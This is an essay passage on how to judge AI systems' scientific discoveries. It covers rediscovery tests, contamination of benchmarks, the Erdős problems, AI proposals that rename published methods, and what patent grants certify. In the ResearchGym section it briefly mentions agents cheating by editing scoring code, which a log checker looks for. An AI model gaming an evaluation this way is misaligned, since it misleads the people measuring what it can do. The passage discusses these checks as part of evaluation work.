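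Historical data can also be wrong in ways that test data usually aren't. BACON rediscovered the law of refraction, which says that when light passes from air into water, the sines of its two angles (measured from the perpendicular) keep a fixed ratio. The developers had told the program to look at the sines. For centuries, though, the main source of data was a set of tables by Ptolemy, and his figures for air and water fit a different formula perfectly:

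r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water, both in degrees. The fit is suspiciously good, and Heeffer traces it to an ancient habit of adjusting tables so that the steps between entries shrink evenly. A program searching for formulas in Ptolemy's numbers could therefore find the adjustment and miss the law. Kepler, who worked from a nearly identical table, noticed the regularity and concluded that someone had tampered with the measurements. He never found the law of refraction, but that was good scientific judgment, and BACON's table of sines gave the program no occasion to show any.

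Rediscovery tests also leave out hopeless problems, so a system loses nothing by never giving up. In real research this is an expensive habit.

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, call solving a well-posed problem the "easy problem" of science and posing it the "hard problem". One of their examples is STAHLp, a program that rediscovered the role of oxygen from two statements. The first was that mercury consists of its ash (what remains after slow heating) and phlogiston, an inflammable substance that chemists then believed in. The second was that the ash consists of mercury and a colourless gas. STAHLp detected the inconsistency and repaired the statements. But most chemists on the European continent didn't think air could enter into chemical combinations, so Lavoisier first had to change what counted as chemistry, and the second statement presupposes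 that change. Battleday and Gershman also describe AI Feynman, a more recent program that recovered Newton's law of gravity from a table with a column for the gravitational constant.

BACON's developers don't really deny that people did this work. Simon says that suitable data have to come before the search for laws, just as a recipe for rabbit stew begins with catching the rabbit. Langley writes that most work on automated discovery has assumed the data are available, and he leaves problem formulation out of his own review of the field. Simon's disagreement with the critics is about psychology. He thinks people find problems by the same kind of search they use to solve them. His example is a 1935 study of Milwaukee's playground budget, which led him to his life's work on how people make decisions. He may well be right, although he admits to "waving my hands" over how a program would have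 done it. Either way, if people posed the problem, the test didn't measure whether the program could pose one.

### AM chose its own topics

Douglas Lenat's program AM, from 1976, is a harder case for the critics because nobody gave it a target. It started with elementary ideas about sets and about 240 heuristics, rules of thumb that suggested what to explore next and rated how interesting the results were. It went from sets to numbers and arithmetic, and then to prime numbers and unique factorisation. Lenat's own assessment, *Evaluating AM* (1978), says it did this in runs without human guidance. Of the 200 new concepts it defined, about 130 were reasonable for a mathematician to look at, and about two dozen of those were significant. The other 60 or 70 were "real losers", such as an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the word "False" into a third.

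Lenat was unusually strict about what counted as new. An idea had to be unknown to both the program's author and its user, because otherwise the heuristics "might unconsciously encode a path to that knowledge". Only two of AM's 200 ideas passed, and its most famous results, numbers and primes, did not. One of the two was the class of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, which Ramanujan turned out to have defined in 1915. The other was a use for Goldbach's conjecture in geometry: any angle up to 180° is within 1° of the sum of two angles whose sizes in degrees are prime (counting 0 and 1 as primes).

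Lenat also describes the heuristics as "compiled hindsight", since he had gleaned them from mathematicians. Other people could not easily tell how much hindsight they contained. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that the written accounts of AM were misleading about how it worked. Lenat conceded in reply that the thesis listed 243 rules but the program had more like 150, some of them very large pieces of code. He maintained that he had described the control structure correctly, but he agreed that he had not described the rules in enough detail and supported the critics' call for better reporting.

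Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, later found that AM also got help from Lisp, the programming language in which it wrote its concepts. A short Lisp program can check whether two lists are identical by comparing their first elements and then doing the same for the rest. Deleting the comparison of elements leaves a program that checks whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of a number. Many small changes to short Lisp programs produce sensible mathematics because the language is so close to mathematics. When Lenat tried other fields with AM's successor, Eurisko, he had to engineer a notation with the same property. AM chose its own topics, but from a space where good topics were unusually common.

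### AlphaEvolve's two rates

One can only guess from these old programs how rediscovery relates to discovery. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary system that uses a language model, allows a comparison. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported trying it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, most of which ask for the best possible object, such as the densest packing. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in about 5%.

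A developer could truthfully say that the system reached the state of the art 95% of the time, but only about a fifth of those successes were discoveries. The two rates are imperfect measures of ability, because some of the known answers may be the best possible, which no system can improve on. The rates also apply only to problems of a particular kind. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that AlphaEvolve needs a person to formulate the problem and supply a way of scoring answers that takes little compute.

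In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported a larger trial of AlphaEvolve, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known answer in most cases and improved on it in several. The success rate can be much lower when the answer is a proof that somebody has to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a screening of 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which an AI system produced 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that people graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful, and most of those 13 turned out to be rediscoveries.

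AI systems have since made much larger discoveries, including the Navier–Stokes proof, so a reinvented filter is no longer needed to show that a machine can find something new. Rediscovery is now more useful for estimating how often a system succeeds and on what kind of problem. A rediscovery rate used this way should come with a discovery rate from the same set of problems, as AlphaEvolve's did.

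### Reproduction benchmarks

Some benchmarks give the system even more of the answer. In PaperBench, agents try to replicate recent machine-learning papers by writing the code from scratch, and are graded against a detailed checklist for each paper. CORE-Bench also supplies the original code and data. At its hardest level, the agent has to install and run the code without instructions and then answer questions about the output.

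In early 2025 the best agent scored 27% on a subset of PaperBench where human experts scored 41%. Agents from that time are several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. On the hardest CORE-Bench tasks, Gusev and Bernal Neira report a top score of 21% in 2024. A late-2025 model reached 78%, and its maintainers declared the benchmark solved. But on PRBench, a 2026 test that uses physics papers, no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

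Reproduction benchmarks are useful tests of engineering, which takes up a lot of a researcher's time. But an agent reproducing a paper knows what result it should get. If its code reaches 71% accuracy and the paper reports 84%, it can keep looking for mistakes until the numbers match. In new research, 71% might be the right answer, and the agent would have to decide when to stop looking. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all of the engineering but dropped their hypotheses after inconclusive experiments. A reproduction benchmark would have given them credit for the engineering but could not have detected that they dropped their hypotheses.

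### What a success or a failure is worth

A successful rediscovery is decent evidence that a system can solve new problems of the same kind if people again supply the notation and the scoring. Koza's patented controllers and AlphaEvolve's 20% both support this. Rediscovery is poor evidence that the system could have chosen the problem, picked out the relevant variables or recognised a dead end, because people did those things for it.

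Failing a rediscovery task can be more informative than passing one, because the task's framing makes passing easier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system capable of new discoveries in some field would pass 90% of the rediscovery tasks there, and an incapable system would pass 60%. A pass then multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25.

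A failure can have other explanations, though. The original work may be at fault. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a researcher who tried to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers from their text alone and succeeded with only 63.5%. A grader may accept only one answer when several would work, which would have failed most of the circuits that Koza's group evolved to match patents from 2000 and 2001. The system may have had too little computing time or a bad harness. AI abilities are also very uneven, so a system that fails to find a law in a table of measurements may still be able to prove a theorem.

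A single failure to reinvent something known is weak evidence that an AI system can't make discoveries. But if a system fails most of a hundred varied tasks in one field, with plenty of computing time and graders who accept alternative answers, it is probably not ready to make discoveries in that field. Each new model would need to be tested separately.

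## How does contamination distort these tests?

A score on a rediscovery test doesn't show which answers the system remembered and which it worked out. Suppose a fraction c of a test's answers have leaked. If the system gets all of those right, along with a fraction p of the rest, its score is

c + (1 − c)p

In a hypothetical example, a system that can solve 20% of the tasks unaided will score 44% if 30% of the answers have leaked. A system that can solve 44% unaided will get the same score on a test with no leaked answers. Nobody can tell the two systems apart by their scores without knowing what share of the answers leaked, which is hard to estimate because answers can reach a system in several ways.

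### How answers get in

Contamination most obviously enters through training data. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) includes a cautionary example from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered for years how few checks an error-correcting code can have if it must avoid certain patterns in a network of n points. After several false starts, GPT-5 proved that the code needs at least n/2 checks (rounded down). The researchers then found a construction showing that n/2 is enough, and thought they had settled the question. But Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and GPT-5's proof was identical to his. In a fresh session, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper when asked directly. A journal's reviewers could easily have accepted the proof as new, since two experts on the question believed that it was.

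A system with web access can also look up the answer during the test, which turns a rediscovery task into a search task. Evaluators can tell the difference only by reading the logs.

Sometimes earlier papers contain most of the answer, even though no single document contains all of it. This can make a patent look more impressive than it is, because it describes a whole invention and people tend to credit the inventor with all of it. If a published paper stopped one step short of the invention, the AI may have supplied only that step.

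Hints in the prompt are harder to notice. Bubeck and colleagues report a test by the physicist Alex Lupsasca, who had recently found hidden symmetries in an equation for waves around a rotating black hole. GPT-5 Pro had no access to that work. Lupsasca asked it for the symmetries, and after five minutes it wrongly replied that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, he first asked about the same equation in flat space, without the black hole. The model solved that, and when he repeated the original question, it gave the full correct answer in 18 minutes. The warm-up did not give away the answer, but Lupsasca knew there was something to find and that the flat version had the same structure. Someone without that knowledge might well have believed the first reply and stopped.

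A system can also restate a published idea in new words. This is especially likely to inflate acceptances, because a reviewer who doesn't recognise the idea will struggle to find the original with a keyword search.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

One way to prevent a leak is to ask a question whose answer nobody has published. Google tried this in early 2025 with its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, supplied the question. He explains in Imperial's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* that his team chose one it had already explored in the laboratory.

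The question was about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a capsid, a shell that holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Different tails fit different bacteria. Some bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs, which spread by hijacking parts of phages. One family, the capsid-forming PICIs (cf-PICIs), builds its own capsids but has to get tails from elsewhere. Penadés's team had worked out that the same cf-PICI can be found in several bacterial species because the islands use the tails of many phages, which lets them into many hosts.

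The co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis gave the same explanation. The BBC's *AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years* reported that nobody on the team had published or shared the finding. The team's account, *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, adds that some of the system's five leading hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories.

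However, the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that cf-PICIs steal phage tails, and the co-scientist had that paper to work from. At the time, the researchers thought an island could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell, and only this finding was unpublished. Penadés has acknowledged that all the pieces were already in print, though in different places, and credits the system with putting them together.

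The prompt also gave a strong clue by contrasting cf-PICIs with other satellites. The preprint *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) reproduces the research goal, which was to explain why cf-PICIs, "but not other types of PICIs or satellites", are easy to find in different species. As their name indicates, cf-PICIs differ from the others in making their own capsids, so a good place to look for the explanation is the tails they still need from phages.

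The hypothesis was therefore indeed unpublished, but a reader could easily have taken this to mean that the system had little to go on. The test is good evidence that the co-scientist can find scattered results, combine them and rank the right combination first. That is useful, and the team behind the 2023 paper took a while to do it themselves, perhaps because they believed in a limit that the system ignored. The test is much weaker evidence that the system could have reached the hypothesis without the 2023 paper. To find out, someone would have to give it only earlier literature and omit the contrast from the question.

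Comparing the co-scientist's two days with the laboratory's several years is also unfair to the laboratory, because the co-scientist only had to propose the explanation, while the laboratory had to show by experiment that it was right.

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the preprint, also describes a test in which no laboratory had an unpublished answer. The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, oncologists chose from its 30 top candidates, and several killed leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Earlier papers may have pointed to some of these drugs as well, and because oncologists helped choose them, it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the system.

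### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed thousands of mathematical problems. Since 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom has collected them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to Bubeck and colleagues, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Erdős Problem 339, and its first reply named a paper that solved it. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then ran the same kind of search on every Erdős problem listed as open. They found published solutions to ten and partial results on about as many others. In a post he later deleted, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". eWeek's *GPT-5's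 Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published solutions he didn't know about.

The searches were still impressive. The solution to Problem 1043 was a brief aside between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settled Problem 515 mentioned neither Erdős nor the problem, and used different vocabulary. But finding a solution is a different ability from inventing one, and calling the problems "open" had obscured that difference.

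The same thing soon happened to people who were trying to be careful. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of university, were giving batches of open problems to GPT-5.2. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for Problem 333 and said that, as far as they knew, it was the first time a language model had solved an Erdős problem by itself. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), another user pointed out within hours that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper.

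By January 4 the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one, although the search included a forum participant with a good record of finding old solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved first. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the result as the first recognised case of an AI solving an Erdős problem autonomously, but notes that nobody can rule out an earlier solution.

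In the largest early trial, Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 open problems, which produced the 13 meaningful solutions mentioned in the previous section. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, sorted these solutions by origin. In five cases, Aletheia had found a published solution. In three, it produced its own solution, and people later found one already in the literature. The other five seemed to be new, though three of them solved only part of a problem.

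The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts looked harder, and checking the literature took longer than checking the mathematics. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper, for example, had already answered Problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have realised that they were answering Erdős. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. For the three rediscoveries, the team read Aletheia's logs to check that it had not copied the published solution, but they could not rule out that it had picked up the solution in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

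Feng and colleagues speculate that people probably found the remaining solutions years ago too, but never published them because they seemed too minor. This would explain why AI results on these problems duplicated earlier work so often, when human results rarely do. Most of the problems were open because nobody had paid them much attention.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives counts from a public wiki that Terence Tao started to track AI work on the problems. By mid-2026, the wiki had about 60 entries in which AI had worked essentially alone and nobody had found comparable earlier work. For about 25 others, someone later found such work. So roughly three in ten of the results that looked new at first had a precedent, and that share can only rise as people find more old papers.

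The more recent results are much harder to attribute to contamination. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians had worked on this famous problem since 1946. In August OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved three more Erdős problems, and in October it released more than 700 proofs at once. AI can clearly solve open Erdős problems, but the earlier episodes still show how badly a list of successes can mislead when nobody has checked where the answers came from.

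### Plagiarism in AI-written research

Repeated work is harder to recognise in machine learning than in mathematics, because a method can look quite different once someone renames it. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) tested how often AI-written research documents rename existing methods.

Gupta and Pruthi used 50 documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 36 of them as new research proposals, using a procedure from an earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues. Another four were examples from Si's study, and ten were papers by the 2024 version of The AI Scientist. Experts in Si's study had rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told the 13 experts they recruited to presume plagiarism and look for the source, counting only papers up to April 2024, when Claude's training data ended.

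The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one match with the method in one or two earlier papers). A 4 meant the document had taken a large part of its method from two or three papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the researchers behind the source papers to ask whether they agreed.

The source researchers confirmed the accusation for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. Another six accusations got no reply, and counting those brings the figure to 36%. Judging by the study's table of scores, the researchers replied about 18 documents and rejected the accusation for six of them. If they would have confirmed the same share of the unanswered accusations, two thirds, the true figure would be about 32%. Only two of the 50 documents got a score of 1.

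The confirmed cases included two of Si's four examples and three of the ten AI Scientist papers. One of Si's examples proposed using a "resonance graph" to measure how uncertain a language model is. The experts matched it step by step to a 2023 paper that calls the same object a weighted adjacency matrix. Si's reviewers had not noticed the match, probably because they had been asked to rate novelty but not to look for a source.

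The study's main weakness is its lack of human-written proposals for comparison. Experts who presume plagiarism will find some in human work too, and without knowing how much, we can't tell how much worse the AI was. The experts also came from the researchers' own professional networks, and most of them chose which three of five proposals to score. The models date from 2024, so the 24% is weak evidence about current systems. But the study does show that reviewers can rate an idea as novel when it has a clear published source, and an acceptance based on such a rating would be evidence of good paraphrasing rather than research ability.

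### Problems newer than the model

A language model's training data ends at a cutoff date, and developers can test the model on problems that people solved later. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) built such a test, *ResearchGym*, starting with 1,387 papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. An automatic filter removed papers that lacked public code and data, were not experimental or needed too much computing power, which left 90. People then chose five, looking for objective scoring, room for new ideas and a spread of subjects.

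For each paper, the team removed the new method and kept the data, the scoring code and the older methods it was meant to beat. They checked by hand that no hint of the new method remained. They also checked that putting it back reproduced the published scores, so the task could be solved with the materials provided. An agent gets a research goal and up to 24 hours to beat the older methods. A separate program then checks the logs for signs of cheating, such as edits to the scoring code.

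An agent running on GPT-5 beat the older methods in just one of 15 runs, although in that run it also beat the paper's own method. It completed about a quarter of the subtasks on average. Contamination can hardly explain these low scores, since a leak would have raised them.

Researchers often post papers online months before a conference, so a paper published after the cutoff may have been available before it. The team says only that the papers were "likely" too recent. The test also becomes less informative over time. Any model trained on web data from 2026 has probably seen all five papers, so a high score would mean much less than it did for GPT-5.

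Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, deals with the second limit by using unsolved problems. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) contains 68 statements that Bloom picked from the hardest and most interesting problems still open in August 2026. Models work without internet access but have an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. By October 29, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. When someone solves a problem, testers can drop it for any model with a later training cutoff and compare models on the rest. The benchmark will therefore shrink as AI improves. It also remains uncertain whether every problem was really open, although a forgotten solution is less likely for problems that experts care about.

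### Models trained only on old texts

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested a more ambitious test, in which a model trained only on texts up to 1911 would try to discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If this approach works, researchers won't have to wait for new discoveries to test models, because they can use any discovery made since the cutoff.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present what they believe is the largest model of this kind. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. They mention later inventions as possible targets for rediscovery, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Carlson's 1942 xerography patent, but don't report that talkie has rediscovered any. Its abilities are still modest.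 Given a few example programs in Python, a language invented some sixty years after its cutoff, it can sometimes write a correct new one. In one case, it was given a program that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Even this model is contaminated with some later facts, including details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such facts can get in through old books with modern introductions or documents with the wrong date, and the team's filter missed some of them. Modern software for reading scanned pages sometimes inserted modern facts into the text. The team also used two current Claude models to teach talkie to hold a conversation, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour in anachronistic ways.

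A more serious problem is that removing modern text also removes most of the material that makes current models capable. Talkie does worse on standard tests than an identical model trained on the modern web, even on questions that would have made sense in 1930. If talkie fails to invent xerography, it is most likely because it is a weak model. A cutoff of 1911 would leave even less text to train on. Failing Hassabis's test would therefore show almost nothing for now, though a success would be extraordinary if we could be sure that no later text had leaked into the training data.

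An easier way to block recall is to disguise the question. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the terminology of their fields. This makes it harder for a model to match a question to a remembered answer. But whoever writes the puzzle knows the solution and has already decided which facts matter, as with the table of planets given to BACON.

### Overlap searches and unpublished problems

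If testers can't keep the answer out, they can search afterwards for a source. To test several ways of doing this, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write 480 disguised copies of published papers, then asked two models to detect the plagiarism under different conditions.

| What the model had | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The copy and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The copy and a search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
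| The copy only | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The models were good at recognising a copy when shown its source but much worse at finding the source themselves. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, an academic search system, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. Every document in the test was a copy, so the results don't show how often these methods would wrongly flag an original proposal as a copy.

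Searches have probably improved a lot since then. GPT-5 made the same kind of find when it turned up ten Erdős references that human experts had missed. Bloom, Tao and others then began posting failed AI searches on the problem pages. Bubeck and colleagues call such a failed search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. It is soft because a failed search makes an earlier solution less likely but can't rule one out.

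Testing with unpublished results avoids the search. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, used the research questions from two unpublished papers. But such problems are scarce, and letting outsiders check them makes them useless for further tests. News of a result can also spread before publication, which is the issue in the dispute over credit for the Navier–Stokes proof.

Some unpublished answers are also easy to guess. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz asked GPT-5 Pro how brief exposure to a certain sugar-like compound would affect engineered immune cells that attack lymphoma. It predicted that the cells would kill more cancer cells, which matched an unpublished experiment by Unutmaz. The result could not have been in the training data. But the cells could only get better, get worse or stay the same, and Unutmaz had already shown the model related data from the same laboratory.

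### Why a clean cutoff leaves doubt

Even if a tester ensures that the system has seen no trace of the answer, published work may still point directly to it.

Sébastien Bubeck, for example, tested GPT-5 Pro on a recent paper about gradient descent, a standard method that looks for a function's lowest point by taking repeated steps downhill. The paper examines how large the steps can be if no step may bring a larger improvement than the one before. The first version proved that step sizes up to 1/L are safe, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change, and that sizes above 1.75/L are not. A second version proved that all sizes up to 1.75/L are safe. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version and asked it to improve the result. In under 18 minutes, it proved that sizes up to 1.5/L are safe. He checked that it had not searched the web, and its proof was different from the one in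 the second version.

This is about as clean as such a test gets, and the proof was real work. Bubeck thinks it would have taken most experts in the field a few days. But GPT-5 Pro got the question, and exactly where the answer had to lie, from the first version. That version also contained a proof to build on, and Bubeck describes GPT-5's proof as a more standard variant of it.

The same applies to many of the Erdős solutions. Barreto stresses that GPT-5.2's arguments for Problem 728 and several others closely follow earlier human ones. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* describes the systems as mostly "rehashing techniques" from the literature. Human mathematicians do a great deal of this too, so it is hardly cheating, but a new result can therefore be a small step, and we can't tell how small from its date.

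Hassabis's test has the same difficulty. By 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and had used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had published the mathematics of curved spaces that general relativity would need. A model that got from there to the finished theory would have done something remarkable, but it would have started from Einstein's half-finished work. Talkie's helicopter is an even easier target, because by 1930 inventors had been building experimental helicopters for more than twenty years.

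Contamination is a much less plausible explanation for the unit distance result than it was for Problem 333. Mathematicians generally believed that Erdős was right about the unit distance problem, so earlier papers gave a system little reason to look for a counterexample. OpenAI's model found one using tools from algebraic number theory that were already in the literature but that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

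## What does a patent grant certify?

Patent examiners search for earlier versions of an idea, which nobody had done thoroughly for many of the Erdős problems. A patent on a machine's design is therefore some evidence that the design was new. But an American examiner spends only about 19 hours on an application, spread over several years, and considers a narrower question than whether somebody has invented something important.

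### What the examiner decides

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) lists the grounds on which a US examiner can refuse a patent. The invention may be of a kind that nobody can patent, such as a law of nature, or it may have no use. The application may not explain the invention well enough for someone else in the field to make it. The other two grounds depend on the prior art, which is everything public before the filing date. An invention is not new if a single earlier document contains everything the applicant claims, and it is obvious if a person of ordinary skill in the field could have reached it by combining several earlier documents. European law calls non-obviousness an inventive step.

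The law presumes that an application meets these requirements, and an examiner must grant the patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it. Strictly speaking, a grant means that one examiner found no reason to refuse.

None of these grounds concerns whether the invention is valuable, or better than what people already use. Examiners have no laboratories, and they rarely ask for proof that an invention works unless it sounds impossible, like a perpetual-motion machine. A US applicant may include "prophetic" examples, which describe experiments that nobody has run, as long as the wording doesn't present them as real results.

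Under US law, how someone arrived at an invention can't count against it. The same invention can be patented whether it came from a chemist knocking over a flask, a team working for ten years or a program trying 21 million circuits. This is sensible, since the public benefits equally in each case, but it means a grant can't show how much research capability went into the invention.

### One claim from filing to grant

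The legal scope of a patent depends on its claims, each of which is a single sentence listing the features of the invention. *Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, a method of classifying text in which a program splits the text into tokens, runs a neural network on them, and converts the network's output into labels. The rest of this case is made up, but it follows the usual course.

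The examiner searches the prior art and finds a paper that describes all three steps. The claim is not new, so the examiner rejects it and notes where the paper describes each step.

The applicant adds a fourth step, in which the program shows the labels in order of confidence. This step isn't in the paper, so the claim is now new. But the examiner finds an old patent on a search engine that ranks its results by confidence, argues that any competent programmer would have combined that ranking with the paper's method, and rejects the claim as obvious.

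The applicant's attorney then adds a fifth step. If the top two labels are within three percentage points of each other, the program runs the network again on only the second half of the text. The examiner finds nothing like this. The step may be silly, but the method still classifies text, so it has a use. To call the step obvious, the examiner would need a reason why a programmer would have thought of it. There is no such reason, so the examiner allows the claim.

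A strange detail can be easier to patent than a sensible one, because nobody had any reason to publish it. The resulting patent is worth very little, since a competitor can simply leave out the fifth step. That is fair as a legal bargain, because the right granted is as small as the advance. On a list of patents, however, it looks the same as a patent on a major invention. If an AI system had proposed the original method, it would have contributed three steps that everyone knew, and the attorney would have contributed the step that won the patent.

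Narrowing of this kind is routine. Knappich and colleagues collected 3,658 claims from the European Patent Office (EPO), half as first filed and half as granted. A claim's length was a strong clue to which half it belonged to, because applicants get past objections by adding text. The team had to match the two groups for length so that a program couldn't do well just by measuring length.

Matcham and Schankerman (2023), in *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, estimated how much the negotiation achieves, using 20 million US claims and 55 million decisions by examiners. They turned the text of each claim into a list of numbers and measured its distance from every claim that the office had granted before. They then fitted a model of how applicants and examiners bargain, which gave them a minimum distance for a valid claim. More than 80% of claims started out too close to earlier ones.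 After examination, only about 7% of granted claims were still too close, though nearly one patent in five contained at least one of them. (The two figures fit together if a typical patent has about three independent claims, because 1 − 0.93³ is roughly 20%.)

These estimates depend on similarity of wording, which is only a rough guide to how similar inventions are. But they suggest that examiners do a lot of useful work, mostly by narrowing claims. Matcham and Schankerman conclude that the share of applications granted is a misleading measure of how strict a patent office is, because it doesn't reflect how much applicants had to give up.

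### How far persistence gets an applicant

Carley, Hegde and Marco, in *What is the Probability of Receiving a U.S. Patent?*, followed 2.15 million applications filed between 1996 and 2005. Patent Trademark Blog's *What is the utility patent probability of success?* breaks down their results by round. Examiners allowed 11.4% of the applications at once and rejected 86.4%, and the applicants abandoned the rest before any decision. Applicants gave up without answering the first rejection in 14.5% of all cases. When applicants did answer, examiners then allowed about half of the applications (36.1% of all cases).

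Now take an applicant who never gives up. The chance of success at the first decision is about 12% (11.4 out of the 97.8% that got a decision), and the first reply succeeds about half the time. If every later reply succeeds with probability r, the chance of having a patent after n replies is

1 − 0.88 × 0.5 × (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

Later replies may well do worse than the first, so the table tries two values of r.

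| Replies to the examiner | Chance of a patent if r = 0.5 | Chance if r = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 67% |
| 3 | 89% | 75% |
| 4 | 94% | 81% |

This overstates a bad application's chances. People with hopeless cases are more likely to drop out, so the success rate among those who reply reflects better cases than average. But the US system doesn't limit the number of rounds, as Matcham and Schankerman point out, so applicants can keep going for as long as they can afford to. The claim usually gets narrower over those rounds, which is a large part of why persistence works.

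An applicant can also file a continuation, a new application with the same description and different claims. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds That Getting a Patent is Becoming More Difficult* (2014) reports that 55.8% of the original applications succeeded without one. The rate ranged from 42.8% for drugs and medical instruments to 66.6% for electronics. Including continuations raises the rates to about 60% for drugs, 69% for computing and communications, and over 80% for electronics, according to the blog Written Description (2015).

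The rate also depends on the year. Crouch (2026), who tracks every published US application, found that 59% of resolved applications filed in May 2006 had become patents, compared with 82% of those filed in early 2020. A rise of 23 percentage points in 14 years is probably too large to be explained only by inventors and their lawyers getting better at choosing what to file. Crouch's *The Real-Time View* put the rate at about 75% in March 2026. So a developer who announces a patent on a machine's design is reporting the usual result of filing an application and continuing to pay for it.

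### Examiners and their hours

Whether a patent is granted depends a good deal on the examiner, whom the applicant can't choose. *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes* (Lemley and Sampat, 2012) covers nearly 10,000 applications from January 2001. Examiners in their first two years granted about 66% of their cases, while those with at least eight years of experience granted about 78%. The more experienced examiners also cited fewer earlier patents. About 24% of the applications they granted had drawn no objections, compared with 11% for the newer ones.

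The veterans do not seem to have had better applications. Lemley and Sampat interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors about how the office assigns applications. Most supervisors went by the last digit of the serial number, which is unrelated to an invention's quality. The veterans' applications also did not differ from other examiners' in length or in the number of earlier patents held by the applicant.

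When the European Patent Office (EPO) had granted a patent on the same invention, new and experienced US examiners were about equally likely to grant one too. Among applications the EPO had rejected, new examiners granted about 54% and experienced examiners 65%. So a strong application is likely to be granted by almost any examiner, but the outcome for a weak one depends more on which examiner it gets.

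Frakes and Wasserman think the cause is time rather than experience. Each promotion cuts the hours an examiner is allowed per case by 10–15%. The allowance falls from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at the top grade for AI inventions, and from 19.7 to 10.2 for compound tools. Using 1.4 million applications, they followed individual examiners through their promotions, so that any differences between examiners who stay in the job and those who leave would not distort the results. As an examiner's hours fell by half, the share of applications granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. They estimate that giving every examiner the junior allowance would cut the overall grant rate by about 14 points, or nearly a fifth.

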